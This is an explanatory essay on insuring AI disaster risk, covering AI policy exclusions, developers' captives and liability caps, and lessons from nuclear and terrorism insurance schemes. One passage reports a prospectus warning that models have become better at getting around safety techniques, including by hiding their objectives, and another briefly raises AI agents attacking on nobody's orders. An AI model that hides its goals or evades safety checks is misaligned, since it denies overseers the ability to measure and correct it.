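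Insurers usually need a state regulator's approval to use such wordings. By April 2026 regulators had approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that large insurers' subsidiaries had requested, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. As businesses renew their policies, it should become clearer how many other insurers will use their exclusions.

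An AI exclusion removes one of many sources of claims for most businesses. But if a company sells only generative AI, the broadest exclusion would limit its general liability policy to little more than office accidents, such as a visitor falling on the stairs.

Some insurers want to go further than the standard wordings. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover over an unproven accusation. Insurers are also planning exclusions for AI agents. Those exclusions will need to distinguish agents from the automated software businesses have used for decades.

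The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that in many losses it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes. The Berkley wording shows that the concern is real, although brokers also have reason to oppose exclusions because they earn their living by arranging cover.

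### How long silent cover lasts

Where no exclusion applies, a business may still have silent cover. CSIS reproduces a table that makes the shortage of cover look worse than it is. The table lists 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but many of those would be excluded even without AI. Patent claims, for instance, normally need a specialist policy whatever technology is involved.

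Silent cover is hard to rely on because the parties have to agree on what part AI played. Leung and colleagues note that AI could be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or part of the background. If an employee sends money to a thief after a video call with a fake executive, the company might claim under its crime policy or its cyber policy, and each insurer might say the other should pay. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

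New exclusions will end silent cover sooner under some types of policy than others. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later, so an exclusion that starts in 2027 would not remove cover for an injury an AI system caused in 2026. Cyber and professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, so an exclusion added at renewal could remove cover for a mistake made the year before.

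### Captives and contract caps

With so little cover on sale, developers have looked for other ways to manage the risk. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own, and has considered setting aside investors' money to cover losses. CSIS reports that Anthropic has also explored a captive.

Suppose OpenAI put $2 billion into a captive insurer and a court later awarded victims $5 billion. The captive would pay $2 billion and OpenAI would owe the other $3 billion, just as if the money had stayed in its own bank account. A captive can add outside money only by buying reinsurance, and reinsurers have the same worries about AI as other insurers. The captive could still help victims by setting aside $2 billion that managers would otherwise spend on chips, but that benefit would disappear if it lent the money back to OpenAI. A captive also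 doesn't give an outside underwriter a reason to inspect the developer's safety work.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at other providers. If a hospital paid OpenAI $1 million a year and then owed $80 million to patients harmed by the model's advice, it could recover at most $1 million from OpenAI. The hospital's insurer could recover no more, since it takes over only the hospital's rights.

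Copyright is the main exception, since the large developers promise to protect customers against copyright claims. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus also discloses some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

A liability cap in a customer contract doesn't bind people who never signed it. Victims of a blackout or an epidemic could sue a developer for all their losses if they could show that it was legally responsible. The caps therefore protect developers mainly from claims by their customers. Trout argues that competition already encourages companies to avoid accidents that harm their customers, but does much less to prevent accidents that harm bystanders.

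### Is a shared model different from a hurricane or a pandemic?

Because of the caps, customers and their insurers would bear much of the cost of a faulty model. Leung and colleagues say the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover is that many businesses depend on a few models. But insurers already deal with other events that produce thousands of claims at once.

| | Hurricane | Pandemic | Faulty shared model |
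|---|---|---|---|
| Where losses happen | One region | Worldwide | Wherever businesses use the model |
| Evidence for pricing | Long storm records and maps of insured buildings | A few past outbreaks | Very few failures, and little data on who uses which model |
| How it ends | The storm passes within days | It may take years | The developer can withdraw the model once someone finds the fault |
| Whom victims can sue | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | The developer, within the limits of its contracts |

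An insurer can balance Florida's storms against Japan's earthquakes, but a faulty AI model could affect customers in both places on the same day. The contrast with a pandemic is weaker, because a pandemic also causes claims everywhere at once. Unlike a pandemic, a model can be switched off by its developer, although businesses that depend on it would then have to stop work. A fault that caused bad medical advice might also go unnoticed for months. The closest precedent is a failure in ordinary shared software, such as the CrowdStrike outage, which also began with one company's mistake.

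Insurers limit hurricane losses by tracking how many buildings they cover on each stretch of coast. They could likewise track how many of their policyholders use each AI model. Suppose a fault in a model harms 5% of its users and costs each harmed user $1 million. An insurer with 10,000 policyholders would lose $300 million if 60% of them used that model, but only $100 million if it had kept the share to 20%.

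To do this, insurers would have to know which models their customers use. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collect little data on this. The information would also go out of date quickly, because a business can change models in an afternoon.

Tracking exposure to each model provider can protect one insurer, but not all insurers together. If three providers supply more than 80% of deployments, at least one of them has more than a quarter of the market, and a reinsurer that covers many insurers would have roughly the same share of its exposure tied to that provider. Insurers already face correlated losses from hurricanes, but correlation through a shared model is harder to measure and, with so few providers, harder to reduce.

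### Can a trillion-dollar company be judgment-proof?

The developer owes whatever its insurers do not pay, and a high market value does not mean it could pay for a disaster. Anthropic had a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That figure is the price investors put on the company's future profits, but damages awarded by a court must be paid in money.

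Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. The share sale added to that, although Anthropic had told investors it would receive nothing for shares sold by existing owners. If a disaster left the company having to pay much more than its cash, it would have to borrow or sell new shares, and lenders and investors would offer only what they thought the business was then worth.

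The table shows how much of the business would have to survive. It counts $131 billion of the $1.75 trillion as cash and the rest as the value of the business, and it leaves out other debts.

| Damages owed | Share of the business's value that must survive |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | None, since cash is enough |
| $500 billion | 23% |
| $1 trillion | 54% |
| $2 trillion | Anthropic could not pay even if the business kept all its value |

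A disaster that caused such damages would probably also reduce the value of the business. Customers might leave, and a government might order the company to withdraw its models. EconoTimes reports that the prospectus lists regulatory costs and lost trust among the possible results of a severe incident. An AI developer's most valuable asset could be the model that caused the harm, whereas an oil company still owns its oil fields after a spill.

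Other creditors would compete with the victims. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose the business became worthless, and suppliers claimed $400 billion for broken contracts while victims claimed $500 billion. If all had equal rights to the $131 billion, each would receive about 15 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get $73 billion.

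Lawsuits take years, so a developer that survived would have some time to earn the money. Anthropic's cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If it spent all its cash on a $500 billion award, it would need about 47 years at that rate to pay the rest. It would need considerably less time if its cash flow kept growing after the disaster.

Anthropic could therefore pay for a $10 billion accident but probably not for a trillion-dollar one. The amount a developer could pay varies widely. Google could keep earning money from advertising if its AI business failed, while a start-up that released a dangerous model for anyone to download might be unable to pay even $100 million. A developer might also expect the government to rescue it, which Trout calls charity hazard. That expectation weakens the incentive to take care, even for a company that could pay.

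### Are fears about insurability exaggerated?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated. Good evidence supports that view for everyday losses. Marsh's chief executive said in October 2026 that AI had led to very few claims so far, and Studer was not certain that AI had created any risk insurers had never considered, Saini reports. If a doctor gives a patient bad advice after consulting a chatbot, the result is still a malpractice claim, and insurers know roughly what those cost.

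Insurers have also retreated from a new technology before and then returned. They began excluding cyber risks in the late 1990s, and the market for separate cyber policies took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. CSIS is more worried about AI, partly because the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. But a cumulative count can only rise, and this one started low, so the growth is less alarming than it sounds.

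There is much less reason for optimism about catastrophic losses. A few years without a disaster are weak evidence of how likely rare disasters are, and knowing the cost of one malpractice claim does not help an insurer pay 100,000 of them at once.

Experience made cyber insurance easier to price, but it may not do the same for AI insurance. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that happens, an underwriter who relied on the developer's tests would know less about each new model than about the previous one.

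Even if the limit of the largest available policy grew by 20% a year for 20 years, it would rise from $500 million to about $19 billion. That is still less than a tenth of the $243 billion of lost output in the mildest blackout that Lloyd's modeled.

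## Nuclear accidents: liability and insurance under the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance when it began. In 1954 Congress let private American companies own and run reactors, but electric utilities hesitated to build them because one accident could bankrupt the owner. Equipment makers were just as wary, since victims could sue the maker of a faulty part. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover.

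Insurers had no history of accidents on which to base prices and only a few reactors over which to spread the risk. In 1956 a group of them formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, in which each member takes a fixed share of every policy. The pool offered $60 million in coverage, four times the previous record but still far less than an accident could cost.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act required each utility to buy $60 million of insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Congress expected the industry to need this help for ten years, but it has repeatedly renewed the Act, most recently until the end of 2065.

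In 1975 Congress began to phase out the government's share by making the operator of each large reactor liable for up to $5 million after an accident at any of them. When the commission licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, the industry's $400 million and the $160 million of available insurance together reached the $560 million cap, so the government would no longer owe anything after an accident. By then inflation had cut the cap's real value by about 70%. Congress raised it to more than $7 billion in 1988.

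### From a victim's claim to Congress

If a faulty valve caused an accident today, victims could sue the valve's manufacturer, but the plant operator's insurance would pay, because it covers anyone legally responsible except the federal government. This arrangement is called economic channeling. Many other countries channel liability itself, so victims can sue only the operator. Either way, insurers can put all their capacity into one large policy for each site instead of dividing it among the operator and its suppliers. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The law has thus removed most of the accumulation risk, since one accident cannot produce claims under thousands of these policies.

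After a serious accident, the operator is in effect strictly liable, meaning that victims do not have to prove anyone was careless. This applies once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that a substantial amount of radiation escaped and that it has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage outside the plant. The operator and its insurers then lose most of their legal defenses, and a claimant needs to show only the injury or property damage, the financial loss, and that the radiation was the cause. State law sets the standard for smaller accidents, and nearly all states have also adopted strict liability.

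Proving the cause can still be difficult, because doctors cannot yet reliably tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, a dose of 1 gray, which is very high, raised the rate of solid cancers by about 20% in men and 64% in women, according to research reviewed by Arceneaux and colleagues. Radiation would therefore account for about 17% of solid cancers in men who received that dose, and 39% in women. On statistics alone, neither a man nor a woman in this group could show that radiation was more likely than not the cause.

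Compensation for a nuclear accident comes from several layers of funding. Operators must buy the most liability insurance available on reasonable terms, now $500 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This is a lifetime limit, according to American Nuclear Insurers, so a claim paid this year leaves less for the next accident unless the insurance pool agrees to restore it. If damages exceed the insurance, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible surcharge of up to 5%. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this layer industry self-insurance.

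The table applies these amounts to a hypothetical accident that causes $30 billion of damage outside the plant. That is close to the worst case that one operator estimated for its reactor in Louisiana.

| Who pays | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The damaged plant's liability insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Operators of 95 reactors, $158 million for each | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
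| The same operators, a surcharge of $7.9 million for each | $0.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $13.7 billion | $30 billion |

A company with ten reactors would owe about $1.7 billion, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The operator that caused the accident would owe no more per reactor than its competitors. For a smaller accident with $2 billion of damage, companies would owe about $16 million per reactor.

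Victims might wait years for the full amount, because the Act also limits what operators pay each year. Under the figures set in 2018, an operator owed at most $131 million per reactor, before the surcharge, but no more than $20.5 million in any one year, so collecting the largest assessment would have taken more than six years. The yearly limit protects the operators. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the finances of selected operators and concluded that smaller companies, and those with several reactors, might struggle if the yearly bill exceeded $50 million per reactor.

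A federal court would decide how to share the money. Once payments reached 15% of the total, about $2.4 billion, the court would generally have to approve a plan that set priorities among injuries, property damage and illnesses that might appear decades later. If Congress added nothing and the court treated every claim equally, each victim would receive about 54% of their claim. The Act commits Congress to considering further help and sets out a procedure for this, but sets aside no money.

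### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The scheme has faced one major accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. The insurance pool opened a claims office within 24 hours and advanced families money for food and lodging. At the pool's request, families returned several thousand dollars they had not spent. The pool also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families.

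By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the pool had paid about $71 million of the $140 million available. Claimants received $42 million of this, and the rest went on legal and other expenses. Very little radiation had escaped, and nobody found any effect on public health. The accident is therefore good evidence that the pool can pay small claims quickly, but it did not test the assessments on other operators, which now provide 97% of the money.

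The plant's owner had a much larger bill, because the cleanup took 12 years and cost about $973 million. Liability insurance does not cover damage to the operator's own site. The commission responded by requiring operators to carry separate property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, to pay for making a damaged reactor safe. They buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities (*A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*, 2020).

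NEIL, the utilities' own mutual insurer, also reinsures the liability pool. In 2019 it carried about 27% of each private liability policy, so the utilities were partly insuring themselves.

Most claims have been minor or unsuccessful. Between 1957 and 2018, the pool handled 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million, including about $371 million to investigate and fight claims. Insurers say almost all the class actions had no legal basis. AI insurers should still expect a feared technology to attract expensive lawsuits, whether or not it causes much harm.

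### Inspections and the price of a bad record

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to the plants it covers. They gather information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely, according to the insurer's *Engineering for Safety*. Premiums depend mainly on the reactor's size and on how many people and how much property are nearby, but the pool also compares each plant's operating record with those of other plants and applies a surcharge or discount. In the 1980s, this adjustment could range from a 20% discount for a good record to a 30% surcharge for a poor one.

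These adjustments are small in dollars. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so a 30% surcharge would be $330,000. A utility that ignored the risk of a $973 million cleanup would hardly change its behavior to save $330,000, so the inspections probably matter more than the surcharges.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) identifies the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to inspect its own plants, as another source of pressure. NEIL requires its members to belong to it. In one case, after a utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute reported the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of the chief executive and the chief operating officer. Utilities also have a reason to watch each other, since each would have to help pay for another's accident.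 But the federal regulator inspects the same plants, and no one has been able to show how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

The pool also sets aside about 75% of each premium for ten years, then refunds whatever the industry's claims have not used. Operators got back 70% of the premiums they paid in 2008. This lets insurers charge for an uncertain risk and return part of the money if the risk turns out to be small. A similar arrangement could help with AI, where insurers know even less about the risk.

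The pool has not increased the real amount of cover it offers per site in more than 60 years of operation, even though the one major accident in that time used only half the limit. The original $60 million limit was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million the pool offered that year. The pool does, however, now cover far more sites.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years, or one in 20,000?

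Insurers' and the government's estimates of the risk of reactor accidents differed by a factor of fifty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1981 study cited by Trout found that insurance premiums implied one serious accident in 400 reactor-years.

Like the insurers, a government contractor was pessimistic about accident risk in the 1960s. With little operating data, it could rule out only rates above one major accident per 500 reactor-years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

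Premiums are a rough guide to how likely insurers think a total loss is. At 2025 prices, a premium of $1.1 million a year for a $500 million limit implies one total loss every 455 years. If the pool later refunds 70% of the premium, the operator pays $330,000, which implies one total loss about every 1,500 years. The premium also has to cover inspections, lawyers and small claims, so the implied probability of a total loss is lower still.

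The Three Mile Island accident seemed to prove the insurers right because it happened after American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years. In 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one serious accident is about 63% at the insurers' implied rate but only 2% at the official rate.

Later experience fits the 1975 estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years better than a rate of one in 400. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 more reactor-years without another meltdown. The higher rate would have produced about 11 in that time, and the lower rate probably none. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of reactor core damage at 5% over ten years. If that covers the whole fleet of 94 reactors, it means one accident in about 19,000 reactor-years, almost the same as the 1975 estimate.

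That does not settle who was right in 1981, because the industry changed its training, equipment and rules after Three Mile Island, and reactors may have been much more dangerous before the accident than after it. One meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years is also consistent with true rates from about one in 900 reactor-years to one in 200,000. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the official predictions with experience, cites an industry report that found that the study's error margins were perhaps too narrow, though not necessarily by much.

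The two estimates may not describe the same event. An insurer cares about accidents that produce large claims, and the Three Mile Island accident melted much of a reactor core without claims using up the policy. More accident data could show how often reactors melt down, but checking whether premiums were high enough would require data on accidents that spread radiation widely. Counting reactor-years can also mislead when one cause affects several reactors. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns.

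### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics object that the cap lets the industry avoid part of the cost of its accidents. *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy*, the campaign group Environment America's response to the 2024 renewal, argues that taxpayers would have to cover everything above about $16 billion. That assumes Congress would pay; otherwise, the victims would bear the loss.

Reitze and Rowe (1987) criticized the Act as badly underfunded and likely to leave many victims with too little compensation or none. Congress raised the liability cap about tenfold the next year, which answered part of their complaint. But the Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion of damage, over 12 times today's American cap, on a broad count that includes replacement electricity and harm to reputations.

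Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely. The economists Heyes and Heyes estimated $2.3 million per reactor per year in 1998, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. The difference comes largely from the assumed chance of a very expensive accident. For example, the operator of the Fermi plant in Michigan estimated that a worst-case accident would cost $56.8 billion and had about a 1 in 140,000 chance of happening each year. At that probability, the costs above the liability cap would average about $290,000 a year. If the accident were ten times as likely, they would average $2.9 million.

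Opponents challenged the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), arguing that it failed to guarantee adequate compensation and treated victims of nuclear accidents worse than victims of other industrial accidents. A trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court upheld the Act. It reasoned that without the Act, victims would have to sue a utility that might soon run out of money. The Court called the $560 million fund, together with Congress's promise to take whatever further action it thought necessary, "a fair and reasonable substitute" for such lawsuits.

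The Court also rejected the argument that the cap would make utilities careless, because the licensing rules still applied and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses. The Three Mile Island accident nine months later supported the second reason, as the owner's cleanup cost nearly 14 times what insurers paid for liability. But as Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge, the cap gives an operator less financial reason to prevent an enormous release than a large one. The Court upheld the Act as constitutional without finding that the fund was big enough.

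The industry's main defense of the liability cap is that without it there would be no insurance, and perhaps no nuclear power. Utilities and equipment makers have repeatedly told Congress this since 1957. Insurers add that every supplier would otherwise want its own policy, leaving less insurance for the plant operator. All of them benefit from the cap, and American Nuclear Insurers provided much of the insurance chapter in the study by Arceneaux and colleagues.

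Japan's experience weakens the claim that a nuclear industry needs a cap on liability. Japanese law sets no such cap, yet the country's utilities built one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Insurers can limit their own losses with ordinary policy limits, whether or not the law caps the operator's liability. But unlimited liability does not ensure that an operator can pay for everything, and a cap mostly makes the shortfall known in advance. After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government had to support the plant's owner with bonds worth about $60 billion.

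### How far the comparison with AI holds

Trout (2024) treats the nuclear scheme as a successful precedent and proposes similar liability rules for AI developers. Inspection is the most promising part of the comparison. The United States has reactors at fewer than 60 sites, and even fewer companies train frontier models, so an insurer's engineers could visit them all. But a reactor changes little from year to year, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Once a developer releases a model for download, it can also run on thousands of computers that no inspector will see.

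The cost of an accident is harder to share among so few AI developers. Five developers would each have to be liable for about $3.2 billion to match the $15.8 billion that 95 reactors could provide. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, but a start-up could not. A layered fund for AI would also have to allow for the possibility that one disaster hurts all five businesses at once by making customers and governments distrust AI in general.

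Nuclear accidents and AI catastrophes differ greatly in the physical limits on their harm. A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, and most of the damage from an accident falls on the surrounding region. Operators' worst-case estimates for eight American reactors range from $6 billion to $57 billion, though Fukushima suggests that such estimates can be too low. By comparison, the Price-Anderson cap would cover less than 7% of the lost output in the mildest blackout that Lloyd's modeled, and an engineered pandemic could spread worldwide.

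The Supreme Court's point about self-interest is also weaker for AI. A meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, but an epidemic started with a model's help would leave the developer's computers undamaged. The developer might lose customers or face a ban, but it would not automatically have to pay for a billion-dollar cleanup of its own property.

Nuclear insurers rely heavily on a single regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor, makes insurance a condition of the license, and decides when an accident is serious enough to remove the operator's legal defenses. The United States has no comparable licensing law for AI models. An AI insurer would have to do more of the inspection itself, and a developer that disliked the findings could go without cover.

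A reactor accident is easier to trace to its source than an AI-aided attack. Instruments can detect the radiation, and investigators usually know which plant released it. After an AI-aided attack, they might not know which model the attacker used, or whether it helped at all. The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to a nuclear accident in this respect, because one company ran the agents and kept the records. But even nuclear victims can have trouble proving what caused their illness, as the cancer figures show.

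The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who wanted to cause a meltdown would have to attack a guarded plant, but someone who wanted an AI model's help with a weapon could open an account like any other customer. Even nuclear insurers have struggled with deliberate attacks. Several companies left the pool after September 11, 2001, and the rest limited terrorism cover to one amount shared by every plant they insured. The pool now covers terrorism at each site separately, but only because the federal government reinsures that cover. Without federal reinsurance, the pool would probably return to a single shared limit, according to Arceneaux and colleagues.

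## Terrorism: the US government backstop and its yearly loss exercise

The federal reinsurance behind nuclear insurers' terrorism cover is part of a much larger program that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before then, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, including $32.5 billion of insured losses, according to Trout. The insured losses equal about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds of them, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

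Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Lenders often require insurance, so Congress worried that construction and property sales would stall. In 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which set up a backstop, a government promise to pay some of the losses above what private insurers bear.

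Congress meant the program to last three years but has extended it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. Bills before Congress in 2026 would extend it by about seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

### From an attack to a federal payment

The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most commercial property and liability policies, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. It does not set a price, and customers can decline. Roughly 60% to 80% accept, depending on the measure. The program excludes life, health, home and professional liability insurance.

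After an attack, insurers pay their customers' claims and then ask the government for a share. The Treasury secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism, and cannot do so if property and casualty losses are below $5 million. The government pays only if certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a calendar year. Each insurer also bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the program covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more.

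Suppose ten insurers each earned $5 billion in premiums, and an attack costs each of them $3 billion. Each insurer bears a $1 billion deductible and 20% of the other $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in all. The government pays each of them $1.6 billion, a total of $16 billion.

The government must then recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies. Under the law, the private sector is ultimately meant to bear the first $58.7 billion of losses in 2026. The government takes that amount or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller, subtracts what insurers have already paid, and must collect 140% of the difference. In the example, the difference is $16 billion, so the surcharges come to $22.4 billion. The table shows the same ten insurers after larger attacks.

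| | $30 billion attack | $90 billion attack | $150 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $14 billion | $26 billion | $28 billion |
| Government pays | $16 billion | $64 billion | $72 billion |
| Policyholders go unpaid | $0 | $0 | $50 billion |
| Compulsory surcharges afterwards | $22.4 billion | $45.8 billion | $43.0 billion |

Every commercial policyholder in these lines pays the surcharge, including those who declined terrorism cover. Insurers earned $327 billion in these lines in 2025, so $22.4 billion is about 7% of a year's premiums. A bakery that pays $10,000 a year for insurance would owe about $685 in total.

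The deductibles have grown along with premiums and now come to about $65 billion for the whole industry. If losses fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, another attack as expensive as September 11 would cost the government nothing. A real attack would hit some insurers much harder than others, so federal payments would start when total losses were well below $65 billion. The government has never certified an attack, so the formula is untested.

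### Britain charges in advance

American insurers pay nothing in advance for this federal reinsurance, whereas British insurers pay premiums to Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer. They set it up with government support in 1993, after Irish republican bombings in the City of London had led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism cover. Pool Re invests the premiums and uses the fund to pay claims. If the fund runs out, the government lends Pool Re the rest, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re also pays the government for this guarantee.

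The British system builds up money before an attack, while the American one collects it afterwards from businesses that may have had nothing to do with the loss. American insurers, excluding captives, earned about $64 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, so a federal charge of one-tenth would have raised $6.4 billion. But an advance charge makes insurers and their customers more careful only if it rises with the risk.

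Pool Re also reinsures property damage from CBRN weapons. The American program leaves insurers free to exclude it.

### Would an AI disaster count as terrorism?

The Act defines terrorism as a violent act, or one dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, that causes damage in the United States. "An individual or individuals" must have committed it to coerce the American population or to influence the government by coercion. An act that is part of a war declared by Congress does not count, except for workers' compensation coverage.

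| Event | Would it qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political group releases a weapon made with AI help | Probably | A violent act meant to coerce |
| Someone releases the same weapon out of private hatred | Probably not | No attempt to coerce the public or the government |
| Attackers use AI to shut down a power grid or cloud provider | Possibly | Depends on the danger and on the attackers' aim |
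| An AI system causes a blackout by mistake | No | Nobody intended to coerce anyone |
| AI agents attack on nobody's orders | Probably not | Courts ordinarily read "individual" as a human being |

Certification would not help much after a biological attack. The government reimburses insurers only for claims they owe, and insurers can exclude CBRN losses caused by terrorism if they also exclude CBRN losses from every other cause. Workers' compensation, which cannot exclude such attacks, is the main exception. The U.S. Treasury finds that insurers also offer some CBRN cover voluntarily, but probably much less of it in large cities. Life and health insurers would receive nothing from the program.

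Even a very expensive cyberattack might fail the test because, as GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, warns, it may not be violent or dangerous enough. A gang that shuts down a cloud provider for ransom might also fail it, because the gang wants money rather than a change in government policy. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, argues that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure, and calls for a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber losses. An attack by a foreign government could qualify if Congress had not declared war, but the exclusions that Lloyd's requires might leave insurers with no claims to pass on to the federal backstop.

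The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not have qualified as terrorism, because even if OpenAI was careless, it was not trying to coerce anyone. An attack could qualify if someone deliberately released agents to blackmail the government.

### The 2026 attack on data centers

Insurers have little experience from which to estimate terrorism losses, so every year the government describes a hypothetical attack to most of them and asks what they would owe. The exercise is part of a larger data collection that became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. One recent scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive cesium across Atlanta.

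The 2026 scenario takes place in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over the town, with catastrophic effects on 11 data centers and an energy substation. At the same time, malware they planted earlier disables a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all of them after a week, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call*. The instructions give the coordinates of the explosion, the damage at each distance and the share of workers killed.

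The insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion, almost 90% of it from cyber policies.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $5.0 billion |
| Their private reinsurers, within the deductibles | $3.5 billion |
| Government | $4.8 billion |
| Insurers and private reinsurers, above the deductibles | $1.2 billion |

Adding the insurers' answers together overstates the loss from any single attack, because each insurer had to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. One may have assumed a failure at Amazon and another at Microsoft. Insurers were also instructed to assume that infrastructure exclusions would not apply, which pushes the total up further. But the exercise left out small insurers, lawsuits and regulatory fines. The answers are more useful for showing each insurer which of its customers depend on the same provider.

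A terrorist attack could also cause losses above the program's limits. In its 2024 report, the U.S. Treasury modeled attacks on nuclear power plants. Losses exceeded $240 billion in one case with a large release of radioactive material (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). That is more than twice the program's $100 billion cap and about 15 times what the Price-Anderson system could pay.

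### A version for AI

In August 2026 Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his two co-authors proposed a similar yearly exercise for AI disasters. Officials would write a detailed scenario and insurers would estimate the losses, which is work they already employ people to do. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that war games already explore how AI disasters might unfold but do not regularly produce estimates of their cost.

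A government can also compel insurers to take part. Carpenter and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 700 participants in the 2017 terrorism exercise, compared with 57 firms in the scenario exercises that Lloyd's ran in 2023. The terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The government estimates that a large insurer needs about 90 hours to complete the whole 2026 form.

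Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that AI disasters could be global and could trigger one another, whereas the terrorism scenarios are confined to one place or company. They reply that many of the losses would be familiar: an insurer can estimate its claims from a poisoned subway system without knowing whether AI helped to make the poison.

That reply is persuasive for losses under existing policies. An AI exercise could ask insurers what they would owe if a fault in the most widely used model disrupted its customers for a week. Many would have to find out which models their policyholders use, and some would discover silent cover. But as more insurers adopt AI exclusions, the amounts they report would fall toward zero while the harm to society stayed the same. Officials would need to ask for uninsured losses separately, and insurers have less expertise in estimating those.

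The paper also predicts that underwriters will calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to implausible disasters. The current exercise can't do this, because insurers have to assume that the attack has happened and don't have to estimate how likely it is.

### How scenarios become a distribution

An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), divides disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Records of past losses include only the first group. Writing a scenario adds to the second group a disaster that nobody had considered before.

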